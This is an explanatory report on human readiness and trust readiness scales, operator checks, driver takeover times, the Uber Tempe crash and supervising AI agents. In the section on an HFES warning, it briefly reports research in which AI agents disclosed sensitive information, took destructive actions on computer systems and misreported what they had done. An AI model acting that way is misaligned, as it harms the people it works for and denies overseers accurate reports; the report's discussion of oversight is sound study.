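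Yalim and Handley acknowledge several weaknesses. The maintenance case illustrates the method but has no measured results, and they say evidence of fewer human errors or lower costs is still needed. Many of the social criteria, such as "appropriate interpretability", have no standard measure, so two assessors could rate the same system differently. The method also needs experts in both AI and human factors, which small organisations may not be able to afford. The checkpoints cover the interactions a team anticipates, so they may miss complacency that develops after years of reliable service.

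Yalim and Handley are least confident about generative AI, such as large language models. The same request can produce different outputs, conventional reliability measures do not account for invented facts, and the companies that own the models may not disclose how they work. Yalim and Handley think the framework may need "fundamental rethinking" for these systems. Systems built from several interacting models are also hard to rate, because the number of connections to examine grows quickly and no method exists for combining the results.

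### What an update does to a rating

Yalim and Handley want teams to go back to the HRL checkpoints after every significant update, and whenever users' roles or workflows change. They would also give each version a model card (a short document that describes a model and its performance) that records new results on usability, explainability and trust. They concede that "significant" is a matter of judgement, especially if the system learns continuously and has no distinct versions.

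Hobbs and colleagues summarise a scale for machine learning that has a stricter rule for changes. Any change made to a system in service in response to monitoring or user feedback returns the system from level 9 to level 7, where a team from several disciplines tests it again for specific uses. At level 8, the team stress-tests the system and may run it on real data in "shadow mode" to look for a loss of performance before a panel decides whether to deploy it.

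The Army's artillery team went back further, to HRL 1, but it had also changed the hardware and the users' roles. If engineers only retrain the collision-avoidance model and the officer's job stays the same, the research on what officers can see and do at night still applies, but the evidence that officers can work with the model, which comes from the tests at HRL 5 and above, is out of date.

Software may change too often for full retesting. If a trial at sea takes six weeks and the company retrains the model every month, no version will have a current rating. The company could retrain less often, or collect the changes and release them twice a year. Yalim and Handley suggest building automatic bias checks into the software's release process. These checks are quick and cheap, but they examine only the model and would have passed the update that left our officer unsure when to watch.

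To decide whether to retest, the company could run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and count how often their decisions differ. If they differ in 3 encounters out of 1,000, officers can review those three, but if they differ in 200, the company should repeat the trial. Unlike an error count, this count includes improvements, which can also upset an officer's expectations. It would still miss changes in the officers' own work, so someone has to set a date to review that.

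### Rating autonomy and trust separately

The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels rate an autonomous system on one nine-level axis and trust in that system on another. Hobbs and colleagues intended them to supplement the TRL scale.

The autonomy axis covers four aspects of the system. *Assurance* is the extent to which tests have shown that it performs correctly. *Context* is how well developed its role is and how far engineers have fitted it into its intended environment. *Implementation* is the maturity of the code. *Operations* is the maturity of the working relationship between the system and its operators. Three of the nine levels show how the demands grow:

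| Aspect | STAR 2 | STAR 5 | STAR 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Performance measures and safety concerns identified | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs | All formal tests passed, including stress tests |
| Context | Simulations with simplified models or perfect data | Needs for computing power, memory and data established | Algorithms integrated into the system that will use them |
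| Implementation | Research code, for researchers only | Prototypes of all algorithms complete | All development and integration complete |
| Operations | Users' concerns identified | Interface shows operators what the system perceives and how it decides | Tests confirm that operators understand it well enough to direct it |

STAR 7 appears to contain an error. Its implementation requirement repeats the wording of STAR 3, which describes early prototypes, although STAR 6 already requires code that meets every standard for flight. STAR 9 is harder to reach than TRL 9 because the system must have succeeded in more than one programme, so a system built for a single probe could remain at STAR 8 even after a perfect mission.

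Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical spacecraft that docks with a satellite to service it. Neil Armstrong flew the first docking by hand in 1966, and two Soviet craft docked automatically a year later. The new element in the example is the controller, a neural network that learns to dock by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score).

The company starts at STAR 1 with a concept for software that suggests courses of action to operators. At STAR 2 it identifies the user, an operator in a ground control room, and trains a first version on a model that treats the spacecraft as a single point. By STAR 3 the simulated craft can also rotate. The engineers cannot fully see how the network selects actions, so they begin work on run-time assurance, separate software that keeps those actions within safe limits. They also ask operators which settings they want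 to adjust. At STAR 4 operators watch demonstrations and tell the engineers what data they need to judge whether an approach is safe.

At STAR 5, the operators work with a prototype on a ground-based stand-in for the spacecraft. The software moves to flight hardware at STAR 6 and into orbit at STAR 7, where the real satellite practises with a simulated one, so they cannot collide. At STAR 8, two real spacecraft dock. Before each phase, the approaching spacecraft, called the chaser, plans its actions and requests the operators' approval. After docking, it undocks, backs away and tries again from another angle or in different light. The system reaches STAR 9 after successful missions in several programmes, and monitoring continues for as long as it flies.

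The operator's job changes from choosing among several courses of action at STAR 1 to approving or refusing the software's choice at STAR 8. In the example, this change counts as progress along a single scale. But as with the ship's decision aid, tests of the first job are weak evidence of readiness for the second.

### The nine trust readiness levels

The second axis consists of trust readiness levels (TrRLs). Designers judge the system first, followed by testers and then operators. Hobbs and colleagues chose two criteria from research on trust. The system's performance has to be acceptable, and it has to be understandable, by which they mean "traceable and logical".

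| Level | What the level requires | In the docking example |
|---|---|---|
| TrRL 1 | The designer finds the concept's performance acceptable | The approach seems reasonable to the designer |
| TrRL 2 | The designer understands how it performs its task | Simulated performance matches the designer's expectations |
| TrRL 3 | A tester finds its performance acceptable and understandable | Performance is acceptable in simulated tests |
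| TrRL 4 | The same, across several task conditions, including some that could cause errors | A tester accepts it across several conditions |
| TrRL 5 | An operator finds it acceptable and understandable in a simulated environment | An operator accepts it on the ground-based stand-in |
| TrRL 6 | The same, in a relevant environment | Operators accept it on the flight hardware |
| TrRL 7 | The same, in an operational environment | It is acceptable for a set of planned tasks in orbit |
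| TrRL 8 | The same, across several task conditions, including some known to cause errors | An operator accepts it from varied starting positions and for other tasks, such as inspection |
| TrRL 9 | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it across several task conditions | Operators universally accept it and ask to use it |

The docking example is less demanding than the definitions. From TrRL 3 upwards, it mentions only whether people accept the system, not whether they understand it. It also omits the conditions that cause errors. These omissions are serious for a neural network, because operators can easily come to accept a controller that docks successfully, even though its designers themselves may struggle to explain why it fired a thruster.

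Comparing the two axes can expose two mismatches. Hobbs and colleagues associate high trust and low readiness with over-confidence, and low trust and high readiness with under-confidence. Suppose operators have watched the spacecraft complete a dozen planned dockings in good light and want to use it routinely, but the engineers have not yet run the stress tests. The system might be at TrRL 7 and STAR 6. If low sun then blinds its camera, the operators may let the approach continue because every earlier one went well. In the opposite case, the system has passed all its tests, but the operators still fly by hand because they remember an early version that kept aborting. This takes more of their time, and a small team that docks by hand cannot look after many spacecraft. Operators can easily become under-confident. One pilot in research that Hobbs and colleagues cite said that a single mistake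 would probably lead pilots to switch a system off and lose its benefits.

The axes partly depend on each other, although Hobbs and colleagues call them orthogonal. An operator cannot judge a system in orbit, as TrRL 7 requires, until it is there, normally at STAR 7. A system that no operator has evaluated cannot reach STAR 8, which requires operators to have shown that they understand it. A team that follows both sets of definitions should therefore seldom find a large gap. Large gaps are more likely when a team skips steps, or when operators' trust changes after the level has been recorded.

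### Acceptance is not calibration

A more basic problem with the trust axis is that its top level, TrRL 9, requires universal acceptance, but operators whose trust is well calibrated do not accept a system in all conditions. Suppose the docking software succeeds in 99 of 100 approaches in good light and 70 of 100 when the sun is low. Nine of ten operators would use it in any light, and the tenth would use it only in good light. The tenth operator's trust is the best calibrated, but her refusal to use the software in low sun keeps the system from TrRL 9. A manager could reach that level by persuading her to use it in any light, which would make the docking more dangerous.

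Hobbs and colleagues would probably answer that TrRL 9 also requires operators to understand the system, and that nobody who understood it would use it in low sun. That is a fair reading, since they describe calibration as paramount, but the definition would be clearer if it required operators to agree on when the system should *not* be used. Operators with the same understanding of the software could still reasonably disagree about whether its performance is acceptable, because a mission with plenty of propellant can tolerate an aborted approach and another may not.

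The best feature of the trust levels is that they require people to see the system in difficult conditions. At TrRL 4 the tester's trials include conditions that could cause errors, and at TrRL 8 the operator's trials include conditions known to cause them, so somebody must have found out by then where the system fails. Seeing failures matters because people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust sharply after its first mistake. An operator who has seen only successes has no way of learning the system's limits. An operator who sees a failure may still draw the wrong lesson from it. To find out whether her trust is calibrated, somebody has to compare it with the system's performance in each kind of condition.

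The nine levels on this axis also leave out some people whose trust matters. Hobbs and colleagues note that scientists who use a mission's data must trust that autonomous software did not distort it, and that managers and regulators have their own reasons for caution. For example, a rover's operators could be satisfied with software whose choice of rocks biases the scientists' results.

Hobbs and colleagues offered the levels in 2022 as a starting point for discussion. They expected the trust criteria to need more research, and asked anyone who applied the levels to space autonomy to report both successes and failures. Their docking case is hypothetical, so it illustrates the definitions but doesn't validate them. Validation would require evidence on whether raters agree and whether higher ratings go with better results in use. The HRL scale still lacks this evidence too.

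### A ferry, control centres and cars

In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) retrospectively assessed the human readiness of a project in Norway to build an autonomous ferry that operators on shore would monitor. The technology was at TRL 4 to 5, but the project had only partly met the criteria for HRL 1 and HRL 2. Because the standard requires a "yes" on every criterion, the project had not yet completed even the first level.

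The low rating made the project look worse than it was, because the project had done a lot of work on human factors but had not documented it systematically or organised it by level. The rating reflected gaps in both the work and the documentation, and a manager who saw only the number could not have told them apart.

To fill the gaps at HRL 1, the project added material on how the operator's role changes when she moves from steering a ferry to supervising it from a distance. For HRL 2, it added guidelines on alarms and on the information she needs, a list of possible human errors, and measures such as workload and how accurately she understands what the ferry is doing. Next, at HRL 3, the project would look systematically for hazards. Under the draft standard's matrix, the ferry would have been a very high risk at TRL 5 even with HRL 2 complete.

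Johnsen and Aminoff conclude that the scale is useful for technology-minded projects with little human factors expertise, such as start-ups and university teams. The case partly supports this, because the assessment prompted work that had been missing or scattered. But they do not report that the assessment improved the ferry's design, and one project assessed in retrospect cannot show that the scale worked better than an experienced specialist with a different checklist would have.

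The oil and gas adaptation matches the human readiness level (HRL) scale to two methods that the industry already uses. ISO 11064 is an international standard for designing control rooms, and CRIOP is a Norwegian method for checking them with checklists and accident scenarios. HRL 1 to 3 correspond to project clarification, HRL 4 to analysis, HRL 5 to conceptual design, HRL 6 to 8 to detailed design and construction, and HRL 9 to operation. No control centre was rated. The two methods supply some of the tests that the HRL standard does not prescribe. CRIOP is especially useful because experienced users work through critical scenarios together, which can reveal that people do a job differently from how the procedures describe it.

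In its work on shipping, ABS found no standardised way to measure HRLs. It suggests measures for each level and advises shipowners to demand HRL documents from vendors, but it does not rate a system. It also extends the scale to cover training effectiveness, staffing and organisational readiness. These are worth checking before a ship sails, but including them in the scale means that a vendor who follows the published standard and a shipowner who follows ABS could mean different things by "HRL 7".

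There is less evidence on automated driving. The abstract of *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* mentions examples from transport but gives no rating of an automated car. Yalim and Handley cite crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot as a case of over-reliance but do not rate Autopilot. They expect their criteria would need substantial changes for autonomous navigation.

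Parts of rating a car would be difficult. The representative users would be drivers of all ages, most without special training. A realistic test at HRL 6 would have to include takeover requests made while the driver is looking at something else. A manufacturer that updates its cars overnight also changes the system for every owner at once, whereas a shipping company can brief its officers before the next voyage.

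### A proposed test standard and a warning

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has begun work on a standard for testing AI together with the people who use it, called Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation, or HAISTE (HFES, *Proposed Standard*, 2025). A working group formed in October 2024 has drafted an outline. Its 12 members come from the US Department of Defense, industry, universities and other countries. The Society announced the proposal in August 2025 and gave interested parties until 4 September to volunteer for the consultation. It plans HAISTE as guidance for industry. The Society's standards page lists HAISTE as a proposal, so developers cannot yet use it to certify anything (HFES, *Proposed New Standard*).

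Testers would have to examine whether people can achieve their goals with the AI, whether they notice and respond properly when it is wrong, and whether having it makes their own performance worse. If an officer spots 95% of dangerous vessels by herself but only 85% when she can rely on the system, testing the software and the officer separately will not reveal the loss. Testing would begin early in development, follow the human readiness levels and continue as the AI changes after release.

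HAISTE could supply the methods and measures that Yalim and Handley's social criteria lack. HFES has excluded privacy, software security, legal compliance and tests of the AI alone from the proposal, so a team would still need other standards for the technical criterion at each level and for the privacy review at HRL 9. The proposal also covers people who are affected by the system but never operate it, presumably including the crew of a fishing boat in the path of an autonomous ship.

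HFES took a stronger public position in *The AI Danger In the Making* (March 2026), which warned that a push to put untested, immature AI into defence operations endangered troops and bystanders. The warning followed a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic. By HFES's account, the government pressed Anthropic to let the military use its AI without constraints and, when Anthropic refused, withdrew the company's contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk.

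The warning rests on two arguments. The first is that AI is not reliable enough. HFES cites research in which AI agents disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on computer systems and misreported what they had done. Some of its other evidence is older, including a 2024 study of references invented by ChatGPT and Bard, and any list of faults in particular models will go out of date as the models change. The second argument, which depends less on particular models, is that people supervise automation badly. They misunderstand what it is doing, lose track of the situation, rely too much on its suggestions and let their manual skills fade. Decades of research support this, and more capable AI will not necessarily help, because a system that seldom fails gives its supervisors little practice in catching failures.

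The Society asked Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport, unless it meets certain conditions. The AI must show people its current state, its goals, what it is about to do and how well it can handle the situation ahead. It must be accountable to human decision makers and protected against manipulation. Testing must have shown that it performs accurately where people will use it, that unexpected behaviour can be detected and corrected, and that the people monitoring it can understand its decisions and respond to its errors.

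These conditions overlap heavily with the upper human readiness levels, but the Society did not ask Congress to require a minimum HRL. It also did not define how much testing is enough, so a determined agency could declare almost any system "carefully tested". Such a law would need agreed methods for testing people and AI together, and the Society's standard for that is still a proposal.

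## How to check that the operators themselves are ready

A human readiness level does not cover the condition of the people who will operate a system, so an organisation has to check them separately. It has to repeat these checks because an officer's alertness can change within a single watch, even though her knowledge of her ship's collision-avoidance system may last for months.

### Six checks

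The table lists what a shipping company could check in its officers. The measures and failing results are examples, and each company would have to set its own limits for the traffic its ships meet.

| What to check | Measure | A failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Show her 20 recorded encounters and ask which ones the system would handle badly | She picks out the heavy rain but misses the fishing boats |
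| Practised skill | Have her steer through a busy crossing in a simulator without the system | She turns late, overcorrects and passes too close |
| Workload | Add a routine task, such as answering radio calls, and time her answers | Her answers slow down or stop as traffic builds up |
| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask where each vessel is and where it will be in three minutes | She knows where the ferry is but not that it will cross her bow |
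| Fatigue | Record her sleep over two days and give her a short reaction-time test before the watch | She has slept six hours in two nights, or repeatedly fails to react |
| Ability to take over in time | Trigger an unannounced failure late in a quiet simulated watch and time her first deliberate action | She acts correctly, but after the last safe moment to turn |

A good result on one check cannot make up for a bad one on another. A rested officer who steers well is still not ready if she does not know that a ferry is turning towards her.

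Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what will happen next. The freeze-and-ask test in the table is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) instead asks questions while the task continues and times the answers. Mica Endsley, who also helped write the HRL standard, has published one meta-analysis comparing the two methods and another on how objective measures diverge from people's own ratings. Both are listed in Exaly's *Mica R Endsley List of Publications by Year* (2024). An officer's rating of her own awareness is therefore a poor substitute for her answers to factual questions, such as where the ferry is.

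Written exams have a similar weakness as a test of knowledge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, says that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. It also describes how manual skill shows when operators move a process to a new setting. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. A simulator can similarly count an officer's course corrections.

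### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Automation usually leaves people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that this arrangement weakens the abilities people need to do so.

Attention is the first thing operators lose, within about half an hour even when they are highly motivated. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

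Manual skill also fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be skilled at manual control. Operators need that skill most when they take over, because something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would never acquire.

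The operator also takes over when she knows least about the situation. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds can't do this and must decide on minimal information. Automation can make this worse by compensating for a fault until the fault is too large to control. For example, an autopilot that steadily corrects for a jammed rudder could keep a ship on course and hide the problem from the officer.

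Endsley calls the general pattern the "automation conundrum". In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on autonomy, she writes that adding autonomy and making it more reliable lowers operators' situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over. Figures for 2017 in her *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018) suggest how sharply practice at taking over declines as automation becomes more reliable. Mercedes-Benz's test cars in California averaged 4.5 miles between exits from automated mode, and Waymo's averaged 5,596. At 100 miles a day, a Mercedes test driver would have had about 22 exits a day and a Waymo driver one every eight weeks.

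As with the retrained collision-avoidance model, a more reliable system can therefore result in more uncaught errors, but only up to a point. If a system fails 100 times a year across a fleet and officers catch 90 of the failures, 10 go uncaught. A new version that fails fewer than 10 times a year is safer even if officers catch none of its failures. The conundrum matters most for systems that are reliable enough to make supervisors less vigilant but still fail often enough to need supervision.

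Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is not possible. Training fast reactions requires a realistic simulator. Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has anticipated, so training should also cover general strategies for diagnosing faults. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. Her advice is expensive to follow because the systems that least often need human help may need the most investment in training.

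### What road rules ask of the driver

Researchers and regulators have studied the handover from machine to human most closely in cars. Under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance, the system helps with the driving but never completely takes it over, so the driver supervises it and remains responsible. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an automated lane-keeping system does the driving itself and manages all situations, including failures, until the driver has to take over. Until then, the driver may watch a film on the car's screen but must remain available.

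Regulation 157 came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. When the system signals that the driver must take over, the car must immediately shut off whatever the driver was using on its built-in displays, and it must be able to stop by itself if the driver does not respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

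*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) covers general vehicle safety, including systems that monitor whether the driver of an automated vehicle is available to take over. European Union rules exempt fully automated vehicles from this monitoring, which makes sense because nobody in them has to take over.

An operator can be available without being ready to take control. A camera can show that a driver is in his seat with his eyes open, but not that he has noticed the lorry in the next lane. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites two studies which found that the time drivers take to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands back on the wheel, hardly changes from one situation to another. The time they need to understand the situation does vary, and a steering-wheel sensor that detects hands cannot measure it.

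### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time budget is how long the car keeps driving after the request.

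Average takeover times vary widely. One analysis in the review covers 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Another covers 520 cases from the research literature, with averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably alert test drivers, so their times are a poor guide to how fast an ordinary owner would respond.

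The experiments in the review vary the driver, the distraction and the traffic:

| Experiment | Conditions | Mean takeover times | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber and colleagues (2016) | Younger and older drivers, with and without a phone conversation, in three densities of traffic; urgent | 2.41 to 3.70 s | 0.88 to 1.44 s |
| Li and colleagues (2018) | Younger and older drivers who were reading; light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 s (younger), 4.33 s (older) | 1.79 s, 1.84 s |
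| Yoon and colleagues (2019) | Phone conversation or video, with requests by sight, sound, vibration or a mix; light traffic, urgent | 1.88 to 2.56 s | 0.80 to 1.35 s |

Drivers in the first experiment took longer to respond in denser traffic, with times rising from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds for younger drivers who were not on the phone. Age made no significant difference in that experiment, but older drivers were slower in the second. In the third, drivers who were watching a video and received the request by both sight and vibration had the fastest mean response time.

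Drivers respond sooner when they have less time to take over, but they also tend to overreact and drive worse. A mean takeover time measured with a five-second budget therefore does not show how long drivers would take with ten seconds, or how well they would drive. A test should also record what happens after the driver's first input, such as hard braking, drifting out of the lane and collisions.

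### Why the mean is the wrong criterion

Suppose a manufacturer tests two warning signals on ten drivers each. With the first signal, nine drivers respond in 2 seconds and one takes 12, a mean of 3 seconds. With the second, all ten take 4 seconds. If the car allows 6 seconds, every driver responds in time to the second signal, but one in ten responds too late to the first, even though its mean is lower.

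Real takeover times look more like the first group's. Liang and colleagues report that their distribution typically has a long tail of slow responses, so some drivers need much more time than the average. The older readers in Li and colleagues' experiment had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a standard shape for data with a long upper tail, the results for 1,000 takeovers would be roughly these:

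| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the mean) | 420 |
| 6 s | 160 |
| 8 s | 44 |
| 10 s | 12 |

If the time budget equalled the mean response time, about four drivers in ten would respond too late. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 156 metres in the mean response time, but about 280 metres before the slowest 5% of these drivers have done anything deliberate. Drivers under pressure would respond faster than these drivers did while reading, so the upper rows of the table probably overstate the failures. But some drivers still take much longer than average when the situation is urgent. In Körber and colleagues' experiment, younger drivers who were on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, and the same calculation gives about 7.5 seconds for the slowest 1%.

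The criterion should therefore be the share of drivers who take over safely within the time available. A small trial cannot show that failures are rare. If all 40 drivers in a trial succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 drivers with no failures. Testing 30 drivers ten times each would not be equivalent, because after the first surprise they will expect another.

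Beyond a certain point, giving every driver more time to take over brings little improvement, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long a particular driver needs in the current situation and adds a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator study of how large a buffer drivers prefer, using nine scenarios that combined three traffic densities with three distracting tasks.

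Adaptive time budgets look promising for events that the car can foresee, such as the end of a mapped motorway. They are less useful in an emergency, because a car that detects an obstacle five seconds away cannot give eight seconds to a driver who needs them. Some predictions of how long a driver needs will also be far off, and drivers are in danger when the prediction is much too short.

### The crash in Tempe

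On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed about the operator's readiness.

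Uber asked the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, take control in emergencies, and record unusual events on a tablet. The design relied heavily on her. If the system detected an emergency that required hard braking, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let her take over, but it did not alert her during that second. If full automated braking could no longer prevent the crash, the system only sounded an alarm and began slowing the car gradually.

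The company had checked operators' driving records before hiring them. It then trained them for three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. They had to pass a written test and a driving test, and then a mentor had to approve them. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

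Uber hardly checked whether operators paid attention once they were alone in the car. A camera faced the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Through such reviews, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. This let it run more cars, but nobody else was there to see whether the operator was paying attention, and the operator now had to handle the tablet as well.

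On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the place where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The last seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
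| 3.9 | Predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Looking down, when an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, which the NTSB judged was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Drivers in the experiments took about that long, on average, to return from another activity, so a supervisor who was available but not already watching would often have been too late. The alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, which left no time to take over.

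The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue and impairment as factors. In terms of the six checks, she had the knowledge and skill she needed and was rested, but she was not aware of the situation and so could not take over in time. Tests before the job could not have revealed this, so the company needed to observe her at work.

The crash can teach something about supervision in general, even though she broke a clear rule and the NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. The NTSB also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails. It listed Uber's lack of measures against this complacency as a contributing factor. It had found drivers relying too much on automation in earlier crashes in Florida and California. Uber had good reason to expect the problem,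 with 18 other operators caught in less than a year.

The problem would have taken little effort to find. A supervisor who looked at ten randomly chosen moments of that night's driving would have had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.66^10) of seeing the operator looking down at least once. Looking down does not prove phone use, but a few such frames would have been reason to watch the rest. Whether checks of earlier trips would have caught her depends on how she behaved on them.

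When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and introduced annual recertification. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The camera is a much better check, although a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers without noticing them.

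Uber also began leaving the car's factory-fitted emergency braking on during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the braking might have avoided fewer collisions in practice, but the results support Bainbridge's rule that a failure which leaves only seconds needs an automatic response, however good the operator is.

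### Skills for supervising AI agents

Supervisors of AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself, need some of the same abilities and a few new ones. In *There's no "I" in HAT*, a paper on military human-agent teams, Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues propose that everyone who works with an agent should understand what it can do, know who does what in the team, and be confident in managing it. If the agent has more responsibility, its supervisor also needs adaptability, calibrated trust and the ability to see a situation from the agent's point of view. More complex tasks require skill at monitoring the agent's performance.

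They define that last skill as judging another's work accurately and at the right frequency, then acting on the judgement. Checking too rarely lets mistakes through, and checking too often uses time the agent was meant to save. Supervisors also have to know the agent's limits in each function and refresh that knowledge after updates.

Rebensky and colleagues took many of these skills from research on teams of people, so the list is a starting point for selecting and training supervisors, not yet a validated test. They recommend people who are open to new experiences, partly because such people are more willing to let an agent work without immediately overriding it. But this willingness may backfire by leading to over-reliance when the agent is wrong.

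An organisation can test monitoring directly by planting errors. Suppose an agent makes 300 changes to customer records in a test session, 12 of them deliberately wrong. A supervisor stops 9 of the 12 before they take effect, notices 2 afterwards and misses 1. She also stops 30 correct changes. Her detection rate of 11 out of 12 would, on its own, overstate her performance, because she stopped only 9 errors in time and blocked about a tenth of the correct changes.

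Errors in such a test are also far more common than they should be in service, so supervisors stay more alert and score better than they would in real work. An organisation could plant errors in live work instead, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the computer. The organisation could plant one error per supervisor every few weeks, tell supervisors beforehand that it does this, and pool the results. It would learn how well its supervisors do as a group long before it could judge any one of them with much confidence.

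Speed may be the harder problem. A supervisor who has to approve 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each, including the time to understand what it would change. Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than people can and takes more into account, they cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If they have to check the details, the computer must work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient. A supervisor who fails the test at 200 actions an hour might pass at 40, so the result should always state the pace.

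## How to measure an operator's trust and test whether it is calibrated

A supervisor may miss errors because she is too busy to check or because she trusts the system too much to look. She needs less work if she is too busy, but a better sense of where the system fails if she trusts it too much. An organisation therefore has to measure her trust separately from her error count and then compare that trust with the system's performance.

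### What each measure captures

Researchers measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, watching what they do with it, or recording their eye movements and physiological responses while they use it.

| Measure | What it captures | When to take it | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Attitude to the system as a whole | Before first use and after each session | Misses changes during the session |
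| Rating during a mission | Attitude at that moment | Every minute or so, and after important events | Interrupts the work; people ignore the prompts |
| Behaviour: accepting, verifying, overriding | Reliance | At every recommendation | Also depends on workload, stakes and self-confidence |
| Gaze | Where the operator is looking, an indirect sign of checking | Continuously | Differs between people; looking is not the same as noticing |
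| Heart rate and other body signals | Arousal or effort | Continuously | Many causes besides trust; sensors lose data |

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. People mark how far they agree with 12 statements, some about trust and some about distrust. Some of the distrust statements suit a person better than a machine. For example, an officer may not know how far to agree that her collision-avoidance software behaves in an underhanded way.

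In 2020, Wojton and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a shorter questionnaire for people who test systems. Its nine statements produce two scores, one for how well the system performs and one for how well the user understands it. An officer who scores the system high on performance but low on understanding needs an explanation of its limits. If an officer understands the system and still rates its performance poorly, the officer may have found a real fault.

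The understanding score measures only how well people *think* they understand. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) put the TOAST questions to 418 members of the British public who were about to judge an AI system for detecting skin cancer. Participants rated their understanding at 5.65 out of 7 on average after an introduction but before the task, and at 5.62 after 15 cases. To test actual understanding, a tester should ask people to predict where the system will fail.

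Questionnaires also come at the wrong time to explain behaviour. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, note that most require a pause in the task or wait until it ends, by which time trust may have changed. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) notes that trust surveys can be obtrusive, which is a drawback of asking more often. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* therefore chooses measures partly by how quickly trust is likely to change. An end-of-voyage questionnaire might be enough for an officer who has used the same software for two years, but not for her first night with a new version.

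An operator's behaviour is easy to record without interrupting her. Hartzler and colleagues take accepting a recommendation unread as a sign of high trust, checking it first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. If an operator checks a recommendation and then accepts it, her acceptance reflects what she found and is weak evidence of her trust.

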